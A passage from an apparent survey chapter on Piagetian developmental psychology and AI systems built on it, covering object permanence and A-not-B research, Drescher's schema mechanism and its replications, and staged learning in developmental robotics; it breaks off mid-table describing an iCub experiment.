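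Clumsiness doesn't fully explain why babies don't search for hidden toys. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The infants did this more readily when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one, although the action was the same. Munakata proposed that infants remember a hidden toy well enough to affect where they look, but not well enough to guide a reach. On this view, object permanence strengthens gradually, and the age at which a baby "has" it depends on how demanding the test is.

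### The A-not-B error

Babies who do search for hidden toys often make the mistake Jacqueline made with her toy parrot. In the standard test, an experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A, waits three to five seconds and lets the infant reach for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. Infants of eight to ten months usually reach for A again, while most children over twelve months choose B. Piaget believed, as he did in Jacqueline's case, that infants make this mistake because they still tie the toy to the action that recovered it.

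Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and two colleagues rejected this explanation in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001). They treated the task as a problem of deciding where to reach. In their mathematical model, as Smith (2005), in *Cognition as a dynamic system*, explains, three influences compete to set the direction:

- The sight of the two lids creates a weak, steady pull towards both places.
- The hiding of the toy at B creates a strong pull towards B, which soon fades.
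- The memory of earlier reaches creates a lasting pull towards A.

If the infant is allowed to reach at once, the pull towards B should usually be stronger than the habit of reaching to A. After a few seconds the pull has faded, and the habit takes over. The memory of a reach is also specific to the position of the body, since the arm has to move differently when the infant is standing. Smith and her colleagues therefore sat infants down for the A rounds and stood them up for B, and babies of eight and ten months searched correctly. Putting weights on the infants' wrists for only one part of the test had the same effect. These results are hard to explain if the error comes from lacking the concept of a lasting object, since standing up is unlikely to give a baby that concept.

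In *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009) tested the model on 108 nine-month-olds. The experimenter waved one of two identical brown objects, then put it back in view without hiding it. Only the objects' undersides differed between groups, and infants saw the underside only during the waving. Each infant had six rounds at A, then two at B. The table shows how many of the 18 infants in each group reached correctly in both B rounds.

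| Underside of the object | No delay | Three-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 0 | 3 |
| Coloured stripes and dots | 9 | 2 |
| Flashing lights | 10 | 11 |

The delay mattered only when the signal was of medium strength. With a dull signal, infants made the error even without a delay, so forgetting cannot be the only cause. With flashing lights, most avoided the error even after a three-second delay.

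In *Looking closely at infants’ performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, the psychologist Adele Diamond questions whether such experiments concern Piaget's error at all. She points out that Thelen's group usually hid no toy, used lids that blended into the table and put them less than half the usual distance apart. In standard versions, the error is as common after one reach to A as after three. It even appears when the infant has only watched someone else retrieve the toy from A, which is hard to explain with a theory based on memories of reaching.

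Diamond attributes the error to the slow development of two abilities: holding the new place in mind and resisting the urge to repeat a rewarded action. Both depend on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and monkeys with damage there fail in the same ways as infants. Older babies make the error only after longer delays. Diamond found that the necessary delay was about two seconds at seven and a half months and about ten seconds at twelve months.

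Diamond's account fits the classic task better, although the effects of posture and wrist weights suggest that bodily habits also contribute. Neither explanation requires that infants lack a concept or that their thinking suddenly changes in kind. Smith goes further and doubts that infants need an object concept, because the sustained plan to reach already serves the same function as a belief that the toy is there. She keeps Piaget's emphasis on sensing and acting but drops the stages, so an engineer can think a machine needs a body without thinking it needs stages.

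### Uneven mastery and overlapping strategies

Older children come to conserve different quantities at different ages, but if a single mental structure underlay conservation, they should conserve everything at about the same time. Many children conserve number at about six. At seven or eight they accept that a ball of clay rolled into a sausage contains the same amount of clay, but they may still say that its weight has changed. They conserve weight and then volume later, at about the same ages as in Piaget's experiment with dissolving sugar.

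Piaget called such gaps "horizontal décalage" (French for a lag). In 1968 he attributed them to the "resistance" of objects, but Winstanley notes that this does not explain how an object resists. Culture also affects when children acquire concepts. Winstanley describes a 1975 comparison by Pierre Dasen in which Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children from hunting communities acquired spatial concepts sooner than Ebrié children from farming communities in Ivory Coast. The Ebrié children tended to acquire conservation sooner, so each group was ahead in the concepts its way of life required.

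The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children's methods vary even within a single kind of problem. In a 1987 study, he watched children aged about five to seven solve addition problems and asked how they had solved each one. For 3 + 5, a child might count out both numbers on her fingers, start from five and count up three, recall the answer, break the sum into easier parts or guess. Most children used at least three of these methods. In other studies, young children who were given the same problem twice within a few days changed methods about a third of the time.

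Averages had hidden the variety in how children add. Their overall solution times fitted the theory that they always count up from the larger number, but they reported doing so on only about a third of problems. Siegler compared development to overlapping waves, in which good methods gradually become more common and poor ones fade. He saw the same pattern in a 1995 study of number conservation. He trained five-year-olds who had failed the task, and many still judged by length on some trials after giving a correct explanation on others.

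A child who uses a mature method one day and an immature one the next does not belong to a single stage, at least for that task. Siegler's results still allow for order, since the methods tend to peak in use one after another. They also show that a learner can keep an old method while trying a better one, which is useful in a machine.

### Lourenço and Machado's defence

*In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996), by the psychologists Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado, replies to ten common criticisms. They argued that many of these are aimed at claims Piaget never made. He cared about the order of development and regarded the ages as approximate, so finding an ability in younger children than he did does not refute him.

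They also argued that easier tests often measure a different ability. A three-year-old can see at a glance that two short rows each have three objects, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the child understands conservation. Piaget was testing whether the child understood that the number has to stay the same because nobody added or removed anything. Similarly, a baby who looks longer at an odd event may have noticed that something is wrong without being able to think about an object that is out of sight.

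Piaget's defenders replied to the evidence of uneven mastery that his structures describe the form of a child's reasoning in a given area, and that the theory does not predict mastery of every area at once. This is a fair reading of much of what Piaget wrote, but it makes stages less useful to an engineer. If success at conserving number doesn't imply success at conserving weight, no small set of tests can establish that a machine has completed a stage and is ready for the next.

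### Stages from a growing memory

Psychologists known as neo-Piagetians kept the idea of stages but looked for their cause in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed in 1970 that a three-year-old can coordinate one schema beyond those needed to follow the task, and that this number rises by one about every two years, reaching seven at around fifteen. This could explain uneven mastery, because two problems with the same logic can require a child to keep different amounts of information in mind.

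Robbie Case applied a similar idea to a balance beam with weights at different distances from the centre. In his account, a four-year-old judges by which side looks heavier, and a six-year-old counts the weights. An eight-year-old also considers distance when the weights are equal. By ten, a child begins to consider how a difference in distance can offset a difference in weight. Each new method requires the child to keep track of more, so a gradual increase in capacity can cause a sudden improvement once there is enough for the next method.

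Case thought that much of this growth comes from practice, which makes each mental operation faster and leaves more room for others. He and two colleagues tested this in 1982 by having people count the dots on a series of cards and then recall the totals. When adults had to count with newly learned nonsense words, they counted about as slowly as six-year-olds and remembered about as few totals. The adults had lost no brain capacity, so efficiency seems to matter a great deal.

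The neo-Piagetians give the best available reason to expect similar steps in different areas of thought, but their explanation depends on a limit on human memory, which a machine need not share.

### Carey on innate concepts and real discontinuities

Some psychologists think Piaget was wrong about where development starts. According to the theory of core knowledge, associated mainly with Elizabeth Spelke, infants have an innate understanding of objects, number, space and agents. Susan Carey of Harvard University accepts much of this but thinks children's concepts later change in kind.

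Carey's *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* gives several arguments that the concept of an object is innate. Newly hatched chicks keep track of objects with almost no experience, so evolution can evidently build such an ability. Human infants' expectations about different kinds of events also appear together. By two months, babies react when their expectations are violated, both for objects behind screens, which they have seen thousands of times, and for rods lowered into cylinders, which they have probably never seen. If babies learned these expectations from examples, the one about screens should appear first. Finally, Carey knows of no learning process available to a baby that could build the concept of an object from colours, shapes and movements.

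Carey admits that most of the evidence comes from infants at least two months old, who have had time to learn. The argument from learning also depends on how complete the current list of learning processes is, and researchers have begun to test it by giving infants' looking-time problems to AI models trained on video. Carey considers failure on a task weaker evidence than success, because the child may lack some other ability that the task requires. She explains the A-not-B error partly this way, as Diamond does.

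Carey's main example of a discontinuity is counting. Infants have two ways of dealing with number. They can keep track of about three individual objects, and they can estimate larger quantities roughly. When ten- and twelve-month-olds watched experimenters put crackers into two buckets, they crawled to the one with more when the choice was one or two, or two or three, but chose at random between three and four. Neither ability can represent exactly seven. Children get there between about two and four years of age, Carey argues, by a process she calls bootstrapping:

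1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds with no numerical meaning.
2. Over many months she learns that "one" applies to single things, then what "two" means, and then "three".
3. She notices that the next word in the string goes with a set that has one more object.
4. She extends this pattern to the rest of the words and can now count out seven objects on request.

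The resulting system can express thoughts the earlier systems could not, and there is good evidence that it depends on having number words. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen, Carey and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional language and communicated with gestures they had invented. These adults held jobs and used money, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in a set when it had more than three.

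The change may not be as sudden as Carey suggests. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested children who could already count out any set they were asked for. Many did not know that adding one object to a box of five makes six. The insight in step 4 may therefore come well after children learn to count out sets, and spread slowly from small numbers to larger ones.

### What an engineer could use

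The least supported part of Piaget's theory is the claim that a child's whole mind works in one way during each stage. Serov's requirement that a machine start with the sensorimotor stage depends on something close to this claim. The parts of the theory that still have support are narrower in scope, and some are more useful to a designer than others.

The order in which children acquire abilities is the best-established part of stage theory. Children usually understand conservation of amount before weight, and weight before volume. They also learn to find a toy that was moved in plain sight before they can find one that was moved out of sight. A designer could turn such sequences into a series of lessons or a set of tests from easy to hard, but the order alone does not make the early lessons necessary.

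Evidence that one ability depends on another is more valuable, but it is harder to get because someone has to change the earlier ability and see what happens to the later one. Smith describes one experiment that did this. Nine-month-olds often try to reach a toy straight through the side of a transparent box when the opening is elsewhere. Eight-month-olds who had transparent buckets to play with at home for a month learned to look for the opening, while those with opaque buckets did not. The prerequisite was a particular experience, which a designer could provide without reproducing the rest of infancy.

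The idea that children restructure their concepts also holds up, at least in areas such as number. It supports Serov's complaint that Soar's table-clearing robot can never form a symbol for a shard. A general learner needs some way to build concepts that its original concepts cannot express. But Carey's example does not support Serov's insistence that symbols must begin in an agent's own perception and action, because the child gets the number words from other people and recites them for months before she knows what most of them mean.

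## Drescher's schema mechanism

If assimilation and accommodation carry an infant through the sensorimotor stage, a program that has them should go through it too. Gary Drescher spent about a decade at MIT trying to build such a program. He proposed a design in a 1980 paper, before any program existed, and reported results from a partial version in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987). His doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), and a 1991 book with the same title describe the complete "schema mechanism". Seymour Papert, who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, supervised the thesis.

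In 1980 Drescher set two conditions for every part of his design. It had to fit Piaget's account, so he could not build in an ability that infants have to learn. It also had to make sense as engineering and keep working with a realistic number of components. He treated Piaget's theory as a plausible hypothesis, but he needed its sequence of sub-stages as a guide. Babies develop slowly and make strange mistakes, so he thought that without this sequence nobody could tell whether a machine was developing as it should, even if it imitated a baby perfectly.

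### The simulated world

Robert Ramstad, an MIT student, rebuilt Drescher's program and described it in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993). Its world is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, which a simulated robot sees from above. The robot's body stays in one square. Its single hand can reach the nine squares in front of the body, and its gaze covers a window of 5 by 5 squares that can shift to nine positions. Two other objects, each the size of one square, move to the next of their four usual places about every 200 time steps, and only one of them is ever within reach.

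At each step the robot performs one of ten actions. Four move the hand one square, four shift the gaze one square, and two close and open the hand. The program then receives 141 signals, called items, each either on or off.

| Sense | Items | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 9 | Which square the hand is in |
| Gaze position | 9 | Where the gaze is pointing |
| Coarse vision | 25 | Whether each visible square contains something |
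| Detailed vision | 80 | 16 details of whatever is in each of the five central squares |
| Touch | 8 | Contact on each side of the hand and the body |
| Texture | 4 | Surface of an object at the fingers |
| Taste | 4 | Surface of an object at the mouth |
| Grip | 2 | Hand closed; hand holding something |

The names are only for human readers. The program identifies the items and actions by number, and is given no information about which items belong together or which actions affect them. Its situation is like that of a person facing ten unlabelled buttons and 141 unlabelled lights.

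### Schemas as predictions

A schema in this program has a context, an action and a result. One that the program learned is:

touch at the fingers / close the hand / holding something

The schema predicts that if the robot feels something at its fingers and closes its hand, it will end up holding something. The schema is not an instruction to close the hand, and it makes no prediction when the fingers feel nothing.

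Each schema has a reliability, which is roughly the share of recent tries in which the result followed. In the formula Drescher suggested in 1980, a reliability of r becomes (99r + 1)/100 after a success and 99r/100 after a failure. The reliability therefore changes little after one surprise but eventually reflects a lasting change in the world.

The program starts with ten "bare" schemas, one for each action, with no context and no result. Everything else has to come from experience.

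### Marginal attribution

No program could test every possible context. A context can require an item to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so 141 items allow 3¹⁴¹ different contexts for each action, a number with 68 digits.

Drescher first planned for the program to find an action's results by elimination. It would list every unexpected change after the action as a possible result, then strike out those that failed to recur when the action was repeated. A coincidence that recurs with probability p survives n more tries with probability pⁿ, so the list would shrink fast. But a baby's grasp often closes on nothing, and a single miss would strike out "holding something" as a result of grasping. The 1980 paper already acknowledged that results that depend on unknown conditions would be hard to confirm this way.

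The finished program uses statistics instead, in a method that Drescher called marginal attribution:

1. It takes a bare schema, such as "close the hand", and checks which items switch on or off more often after this action than after others.
2. When an item stands out, the program creates a new schema with that item as the result.
3. It then checks whether the new schema succeeds more often when some other item was on, or off, beforehand.
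4. When an item makes a clear difference, the program creates a copy of the schema with that item added to the context.
5. It does the same with the copy, which can gain a further condition.

The bare schema and all the intermediate versions remain in memory. If several items would improve a context, the program chooses the one that is on least often, because it is usually the most specific. The older schema then ignores any trial that its more specific copy covers, so the program can look for other conditions under which the result follows.

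To save memory, the program does not store full records of these comparisons. For each schema and item it keeps a small counter that starts at zero and runs from −15 to 15. (A bare schema has two per item, one for switching on and one for switching off.) Ramstad gives the rules for what moves a counter:

| Question | Evidence for | Evidence against | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action switch the item on? | The item switches on after the action | The item switches on after another action, and no reliable schema predicted it | The item stays off |
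| Does it help if the item is on beforehand? | The result follows when the item was on | The result follows when the item was off | The result does not follow |

Evidence that agrees with the counter's current sign moves it two points further from zero. Evidence that disagrees moves it three points back, but not past zero. From zero, the counter moves two points in the direction of the evidence. When it reaches 15, the program creates the new schema. A context counter can also trigger a new schema at −15, in which case the schema requires the item to be off.

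After the program counts a trial with the action, it waits for one without the action before counting another. It alternates in the same way between trials with an item on and trials with it off. Otherwise, a long series of one kind could fill the counter by itself.

These numbers make a coincidence less likely to fill a counter. If a share q of the relevant events count in favour, a positive counter moves by 2q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is more than 60%. Rare results can still fill the counter, because trials in which nothing happens don't change it. Eight events in favour and none against are enough, however long they take to occur.

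### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot closes its hand 500 times and ends up holding something 40 times. It feels a touch at its fingers beforehand 50 times, including before all 40 successes. In the other ten cases, the hand is already closed and empty, so it cannot take hold of anything.

| Context | Tries | Successes | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40 | 8% |
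| Touch at the fingers | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Touch at the fingers, hand not already closed | 40 | 40 | 100% |

No other action leads to holding something, so nothing lowers the result counter. The eighth success that the program counts brings the counter to 15, and the program creates the schema in the first row, even though that schema fails 92% of the time. Every success comes with a touch, so the counter for touch fills next, and the program creates the schema in the second row.

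The program then compares the new schema's tries with the hand open and with the hand closed. All the successes come with the hand open, so the counter for "hand closed" falls to −15. Because the program alternates between the two, this takes at least eight successes with the hand open and seven failures with the hand closed, so the ten failures are just enough. If the robot picks its actions at random, 500 grasps take about 5,000 steps.

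Adding one condition at a time works here because touch is useful even before the program considers whether the hand is closed. The method can fail when conditions matter only in combination. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance of light at one half, so neither counter would climb steadily, and the program would be likely to miss the pattern.

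### Goal-directed actions

Once Drescher's program has reliable schemas, it can link them so that the result of one supplies the context of the next. To bring the hand to the far left corner, for example, it can follow a series of one-square moves. It then treats "get the hand to the far left corner" as a single new action. Ramstad calls this a goal-directed action, because the steps depend on where the hand starts.

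In the 1989 thesis, the program created such an action when a chain of reliable schemas could usually reach the goal. The book's version created one for every new result it found. For the thesis method, Ramstad allowed up to five schemas in a chain and required a combined reliability of at least 75%. A chain of five schemas that each work 95% of the time just passes, at 77%, while a chain of three that each work 90% of the time fails, at 73%.

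Each new action gets its own bare schema, and the program uses marginal attribution to look for the action's results and contexts, as it does for any other action. It can therefore learn what happens when it brings its hand to a certain place without keeping track of how the hand got there. This resembles the separation of means and ends that Piaget saw when Laurent knocked his father's hand aside to reach a matchbox.

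Marginal attribution normally finds results one item at a time, but the next schema in a chain may require two items to be on together. Searching for every possible combination of results would take far too long, so the program looks for a combination only if it is already the context of a highly reliable schema, since only then would it be useful as a step in a chain.

### Synthetic items

None of the 141 items can represent an object that the robot is not sensing. If the robot looks away from an object, its visual items switch off, just as they would if the object had disappeared. Drescher solved this by letting the program invent new items, which he called synthetic items.

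Suppose the program has the schema "turn the gaze to the left / see an object ahead". The object is in that place about a quarter of the time, so the schema is about 25% reliable. No combination of the existing items can make it much more reliable, because none of them shows where an unseen object is. But successes tend to come in runs, because the object usually stays in one place for many steps. If it is equally likely to move at any step, and moves every 200 steps on average, then ten steps after a success there is about a 95% chance that it is still in the same place.

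The program separately records how often each schema succeeds when its last attempt succeeded. If a schema is unreliable overall but reliable after a success, the program creates a synthetic item for it. The item is on when the schema would succeed if the robot tried it now. In this example, the item effectively means "there is an object over there".

The world does not report whether a synthetic item is on, so the program has to work it out. Ramstad lists the ways it does so:

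- If the robot carries out the schema's action, a success switches the item on and a failure switches it off. This overrides all other evidence.
- If a more specific and reliable version of the schema applies, the item switches on.
- If a condition that strongly counts against success is present, it switches off.
- If the robot has just used another reliable schema that predicts the item's state, the item takes the predicted state.
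- Without new evidence, the item keeps its state for as long as that state has lasted on average in the past. Then it becomes "unknown".

This is a first step towards object permanence, because the program can now represent an object as being in its place while the robot is looking elsewhere. The representation is still quite limited, because it begins as a prediction about one action, much as Piaget thought the parrot's place depended, for Jacqueline, on the movement that had recovered it. It also expires, although that is reasonable in a world where objects move on their own.

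Synthetic items become more like objects when the program connects them. One item may mean that the hand would feel something in a certain square, and another that the eye would see something there. In Drescher's run, the program learned that when the touch item was on, looking at the square would bring an object into view, and it also learned the reverse. In *Learning like a baby*, a survey of programs that learn as infants do, Guerin (2011) calls the result an approximation to the concept of an object, since the item is generally on when the object is there. This description is fair, because the program can use the item in any context or result, as it would use a sensor, but has no general idea that things continue to exist.

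### What the program learned

Drescher ran the program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer, using more than 4,000 of its processors. A run took about a day and ended when the memory was full. The thesis version had room for about 3,600 schemas and the book version for about 7,400. Broadly, the run described in the book went from simple effects to combinations of senses:

1. The first new schema was that closing the hand leaves it closed. The program then found that closing the hand sometimes leads to holding something, and later that this requires a touch at the fingers.
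2. It learned how its own movements change what it senses. For example, it found 55 of the 80 schemas that describe how an object's image shifts within the window when the gaze moves. It also built a nearly complete network of schemas for moving the hand from one square to the next.
3. It learned to bring objects into detailed view, and to distinguish the hand from other objects by combinations of visual details.
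4. With goal-directed actions, it learned to touch what it saw, to look at what it touched and to move its hand into view.
5. It built synthetic items that together formed maps of the objects it could touch and the objects it could see, and then connected the two maps.

Ramstad considered this progression a close match to Piaget's. It does resemble the way Piaget's infants joined looking to grasping, and nobody programmed the order directly. But the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Drescher used Piaget's sequence to guide the mechanism's design, so the sequence was not an independent test. Some of the order was also unavoidable, since a goal-directed action requires reliable schemas to link together and a synthetic item has to start from an unreliable schema.

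That second point still partly supports Piaget. He held that each step is a precondition for the next, and the program shows one way that could be true. But the dependence applies only to this mechanism. A learner with a different design might connect sight and touch from the start.

### Ramstad's twenty runs

Drescher's thesis and book each reported a single run, and a complicated program can succeed because of details its author never describes. Ramstad therefore wrote a new version from the published account, asking Drescher about unclear points. He ran it 20 times with different random choices, which took about 40 days of computing on an ordinary workstation with 16 megabytes of memory. Two runs reached the planned 10,000 steps. The other 18 ran out of space for schemas or for combinations of items sooner, though none before step 7,000.

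Drescher's program alternated between pursuing goals and experimenting. Ramstad's chose actions at random and still learned a great deal. In all 20 runs, it learned that closing the hand leaves it closed. In 19, it learned that closing the hand can lead to holding something, and in 18 of those it also learned that a touch at the fingers makes this more likely. The table shows how many schemas of several kinds the runs produced.

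| What the schemas describe | Fewest in a run | Most in a run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an image shifts when the gaze moves | 30 | 51 | 41.3 |
| The same, with the limits of the gaze | 0 | 16 | 5.5 |
| How the hand moves from square to square | 25 | 46 | 37.5 |
| How to bring the hand to the body | 8 | 20 | 14.7 |
| How the hand looks in detail as it moves | 3 | 129 | 55.8 |

The robot learned the basics of moving its hand and gaze fairly consistently across runs, but whether it learned about rarer events depended heavily on luck. Three runs produced no schema about the limits of the gaze. To learn one, the robot has to keep trying to look past the edge while an object happens to be in the same part of its view.

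In nine runs, the mechanism also produced a schema Ramstad had not expected, in which closing the hand works reliably if the hand starts open. In his version, a closed hand opens by itself after three steps, so if the robot closes a hand that is already closed, it may open again immediately.

Ramstad sorted Drescher's results into 22 kinds and confirmed 11. One kind never appeared, perhaps because the thesis and the book defined it differently. He could not test the other ten because his program could recognise when to create a goal-directed action but could not carry one out.

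Those ten include the results that matter most for Piaget's theory, such as touching what is seen and the maps of unseen objects. Ramstad's program created synthetic items, but he did not analyse what it learned with them. His runs are good evidence that marginal attribution works as Drescher described, but the evidence for the first step towards object permanence still comes from Drescher's own runs.

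### Where the mechanism stops

The simulated world makes the problem much easier. Every object fills one square, so the program never has to work out where one thing ends and another begins. It also receives a ready-made signal for "holding something". Serov would object that a designer has again chosen the starting symbols, although the program can go beyond them by creating synthetic items.

The program needs more time and memory as it learns. It has to check every schema at each step, and Ramstad found that the time per step rose in proportion to the number of schemas. Each schema needs a counter for every item, so 3,600 schemas and 141 items require about half a million counters. In 1980 Drescher guessed that thousands of schemas would be enough for preliminary results but that a realistic system would need millions. A modern computer could easily handle the original world, but with a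 million schemas and a camera that supplied a million on/off signals, the program would need a trillion counters.

The program also never deletes a schema. When it finds a better version, it keeps the old one and all the intermediate steps, and continues to update them. In Piaget's account of accommodation, by contrast, the schema itself changes. Old versions can be useful because a general schema can still apply when a specific one does not, but the memory fills up with schemas the robot has little reason to use.

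In both the thesis and the book, Drescher reported which schemas, actions and synthetic items the program had built, but he did not measure how well the robot achieved its goals. The evidence is therefore only about what the program could predict.

The program never got beyond infancy. According to Johnston, Drescher focused on the first five of Piaget's six sensorimotor sub-stages and assumed the mechanism would also apply to the later stages, but no run tested this. The simulated world contained no other people, no language and nothing to count or pour, so the program could not have reached conservation even on a much faster computer. Guerin also judged the world too simple for common sense and the program too inefficient for a richer world, but thought its three-part schemas and synthetic items were worth keeping.

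### Chaput's layered maps

Harold Chaput (2004), in *The Constructivist Learning Architecture*, tackled the problem of growth by giving the program a fixed amount of space. He used self-organizing maps, a type of neural network in which each unit stores a pattern. When an input arrives, the closest pattern shifts towards it, and so do the patterns in neighbouring units. Common patterns end up with their own units, and similar patterns end up near one another.

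Chaput stacked these maps in layers. The lowest layer learns from the sensors, and higher layers find patterns in what the lower ones have learned. Possible schemas compete for a limited number of units, which limits how many schemas the system can hold. The system can also learn a schema with several conditions at once, without storing every intermediate step. Guerin reports that it reproduced everything Drescher's mechanism could do in the same simulated world. Chaput's system also counts against Serov's view that the schema mechanism is easy to implement only in symbolic architectures.

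Chaput then applied the system to a robot that had to find objects and pick them up. The robot's view was divided into five 12-degree sectors, and its sensors detected only whether each sector contained something. If the robot turned until an object was in the middle sector and then drove forward, the object often drifted to one side because it had not been exactly centered. The sensors could not distinguish a centered object from an off-center one in the same sector, so the system created synthetic items to represent the difference. It learned to turn twice at the start, which let the robot drive straight to the object.

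The layers also kept the robot from failing completely when Chaput altered its vision to simulate damage, because it could fall back on simpler schemas from a lower layer. But each layer stops learning once the next one starts. As Guerin notes, the system cannot then combine several schemas that make the same prediction into a more general one.

### Perotto's CALM and later work

Unlike Drescher's program, Filipo Perotto's system, CALM, can reduce the number of schemas it has learned. It starts with general schemas and, as Guerin describes, changes them in three ways. If a general schema makes a wrong prediction, CALM splits it into more specific ones. If the schema is already too specific to split, CALM drops the part of the prediction that was wrong. And if two specific schemas make the same prediction, CALM can merge them under a broader context. In 2007 Perotto and his colleagues added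 an equivalent of synthetic items. But CALM's agent worked in an abstract environment, so it did not show that the method could work with a real body and noisy sensors.

Michael Holmes and Charles Isbell explained more precisely what synthetic items do. Two situations can look identical to a robot but develop differently, for example because an unseen object is present in only one of them. A synthetic item distinguishes them by summarising what happened earlier. In 2006 Holmes and Isbell proved that a finite tree of past actions and observations can do this perfectly if the world is finite and contains no chance events, and they gave an efficient way to learn the tree. This gives Drescher's idea a sound mathematical basis in simple worlds, but the proof does not cover objects that move at random, as Drescher's did.

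Perotto published a revised account of CALM in 2013, with comments from other researchers, including Guerin and Thórisson. Johnston reports that the main obstacle they identified was getting from sensing and moving to symbols and abstract ideas when the input is rich and noisy. He also found no sign that Drescher, Chaput, Holmes or Isbell had continued this line of work. Other researchers, however, applied schemas to physical robots, including the child-sized humanoid iCub.

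Recent AI agents use schemas for a more practical purpose. *PISA* (2025) describes a memory system whose basic unit is Piaget's schema. Each schema stores a task's goal, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps that carry it out, which may include calls to other software. Like Drescher's schemas, these combine a context with an action, but the steps can be far more complex than moving a hand by one square.

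The robot agent in *STRING* (2026) is closer to Drescher's infant, because it forms schemas from physical experience. While it rehearses tying a knot in a rope, it records how the robot's hands and the table touch different parts of the rope. It identifies events in these records and uses them to write schemas, each listing the measurements needed to test it again. The rehearsals produced five schemas. A new schema counts only as a "candidate experience" until the agent confirms it on other objects.

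That test is stricter in one respect than Drescher's counters, which could fill up through repeated experience with a single object. But the agent starts with a text from its designers, whereas Drescher's program began with ten actions and no information about their effects. *STRING* is therefore evidence that schemas are a useful way to store experience, though it doesn't show whether a mind could build itself from them.

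## Robots that advance when limits are lifted

Drescher's program had all its senses and actions from the start and had to search for connections among all of them. Developmental robotics, the study of robots that acquire skills step by step as children do, narrows this search. The designer restricts what the robot can sense or move, lets it master what remains and then removes a restriction. The designer therefore builds a sequence into the robot's body and senses, whereas Drescher looked for Piaget's sequence in what his program learned.

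Infants have similar limits. Lee, Meng and Chao (2007), in *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, cite a report that a baby's field of view widens from 30 degrees at two weeks to 60 degrees at ten weeks. At two months, the neck muscles are so weak that babies move their heads only for large shifts of gaze. At three months, babies often lock the elbow when they reach and lean from the waist to change the distance, which leaves them fewer joints to control.

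Roboticists use "stage" more loosely than Piaget did. They often mean only the period between lifting one limit and lifting the next, and several such stages can fit into the first six months of Piaget's sensorimotor stage.

### Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate

Mark Lee and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales named their procedure Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) presents it as suitable for any robot and any level of control. The designer first lists the possible limits, plans an order for lifting them and gives the robot a few simple movements. The robot then goes through this cycle:

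1. Lift. The next limit goes, for example when a sensor switches on or a joint comes free. In the first round, nearly all the limits are still in place.
2. Act. If something new has happened recently, the robot tries to repeat the action that went with it. Otherwise it moves spontaneously, which researchers call motor babbling.
3. Record. The program links the movement to what the robot sensed.
4. Saturate. When nothing new has turned up for a long time, the cycle starts again with the next limit.

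The program records its experience in pairs of maps, for instance one for the sensed position of the arm and one for the motor commands that move it. Each map is a flat sheet of overlapping circles called fields, and the program treats all values within a field as the same. Both maps start empty. When a command brings the arm to a new position, the program fills a field in each map and links the two. It can later use the link in reverse to find the command that moves the arm to a target position.

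The program measures novelty as "excitation". A sensation that the robot has not had recently gives its field high excitation, which falls with repetition and time. The robot attends to the most excited field. To detect saturation, the program adds up the excitation across the whole map and checks whether the total has leveled off. The researchers have also used other signs of saturation, such as how many fields the robot has filled.

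Saturation shows only that the robot has stopped finding new things, not that it has learned everything it will need. For example, a robot in an empty room would saturate quickly.

The Aberystwyth group lifted the limits in the order in which infants gain control of their bodies, from the head downwards and from the trunk outwards. The eyes come first, then the neck, and later the arms and waist.

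### One transition in the arm experiments

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with two joints. The arm swept a few centimetres above a table, and a sensor at the fingertip detected objects underneath. Its one reflex drove both motors at full strength, which swung the hand from a resting position at the side to the middle of the body. After each action, the arm returned to that resting position.

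The fingertip sensor was off at first. The arm swung back and forth between its resting place and the body until this movement was no longer new, then began to babble. Each movement continued until the joints could go no further, so the robot discovered only the edge of its reach. When the number of new fields levelled off, the sensor came on.

Lee and colleagues counted the fields in one run, which began with an empty table. By trial 100, the robot had filled 54 fields along the edge, about 85% of those possible. The experimenters put two objects on the table at trial 106. When the arm met an object, it stopped in mid-sweep at a position the robot had never sensed before. That position became the most exciting field on the map, so the robot went back and touched the object again and again. At trial 180 the experimenters moved the objects, and another burst of new fields followed. The robot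 found no more of the edge during this period. Between about trials 300 and 400, when the objects had become familiar, it returned to babbling and filled a few of the missing edge fields.

The robot first groped towards its body, then around the edge of its reach, and pushed objects aside without detecting them. Once it had a sense of touch, it stopped at objects, touched them repeatedly and eventually visited several in turn. Only the change from pushing objects to stopping at them needed a new sense. The other changes in behaviour came from the rise and fall of excitation.

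Lee and colleagues also limited how finely the robot could distinguish positions. They gave it three maps, with fields 40, 20 and 10 units across. Large fields let the robot cover the space quickly, but it can't distinguish positions within the same field. The robot used the coarsest map until it had visited every field, then moved to the next. It switched maps at trials 34 and 68.

These experiments bear on Serov's claim that an unchanging structure cannot go through qualitative changes. The arm's maps, learning rule and measure of novelty stayed as designed, yet its behaviour changed qualitatively. Lee and colleagues quote a 1972 suggestion that gradually removing a constraint could change behaviour in this way without any change in structure. Serov could fairly reply that touching objects in turn is a new habit, well short of a new way of thinking.

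### The long iCub experiment

The Aberystwyth group then applied the approach to a whole upper body. In *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics* (2014), Law, Shaw and colleagues used 15 of the 53 joints of the iCub, a humanoid robot, and modelled the sequence on roughly the first five months of infancy.

| Behaviour | First seen (minutes) | Length of stage (minutes) | What had to come first |
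|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the eyes to a target | 0 | 20 | Nothing |
| Moving eyes and head together | 20 | 40 | Good control of the eyes |
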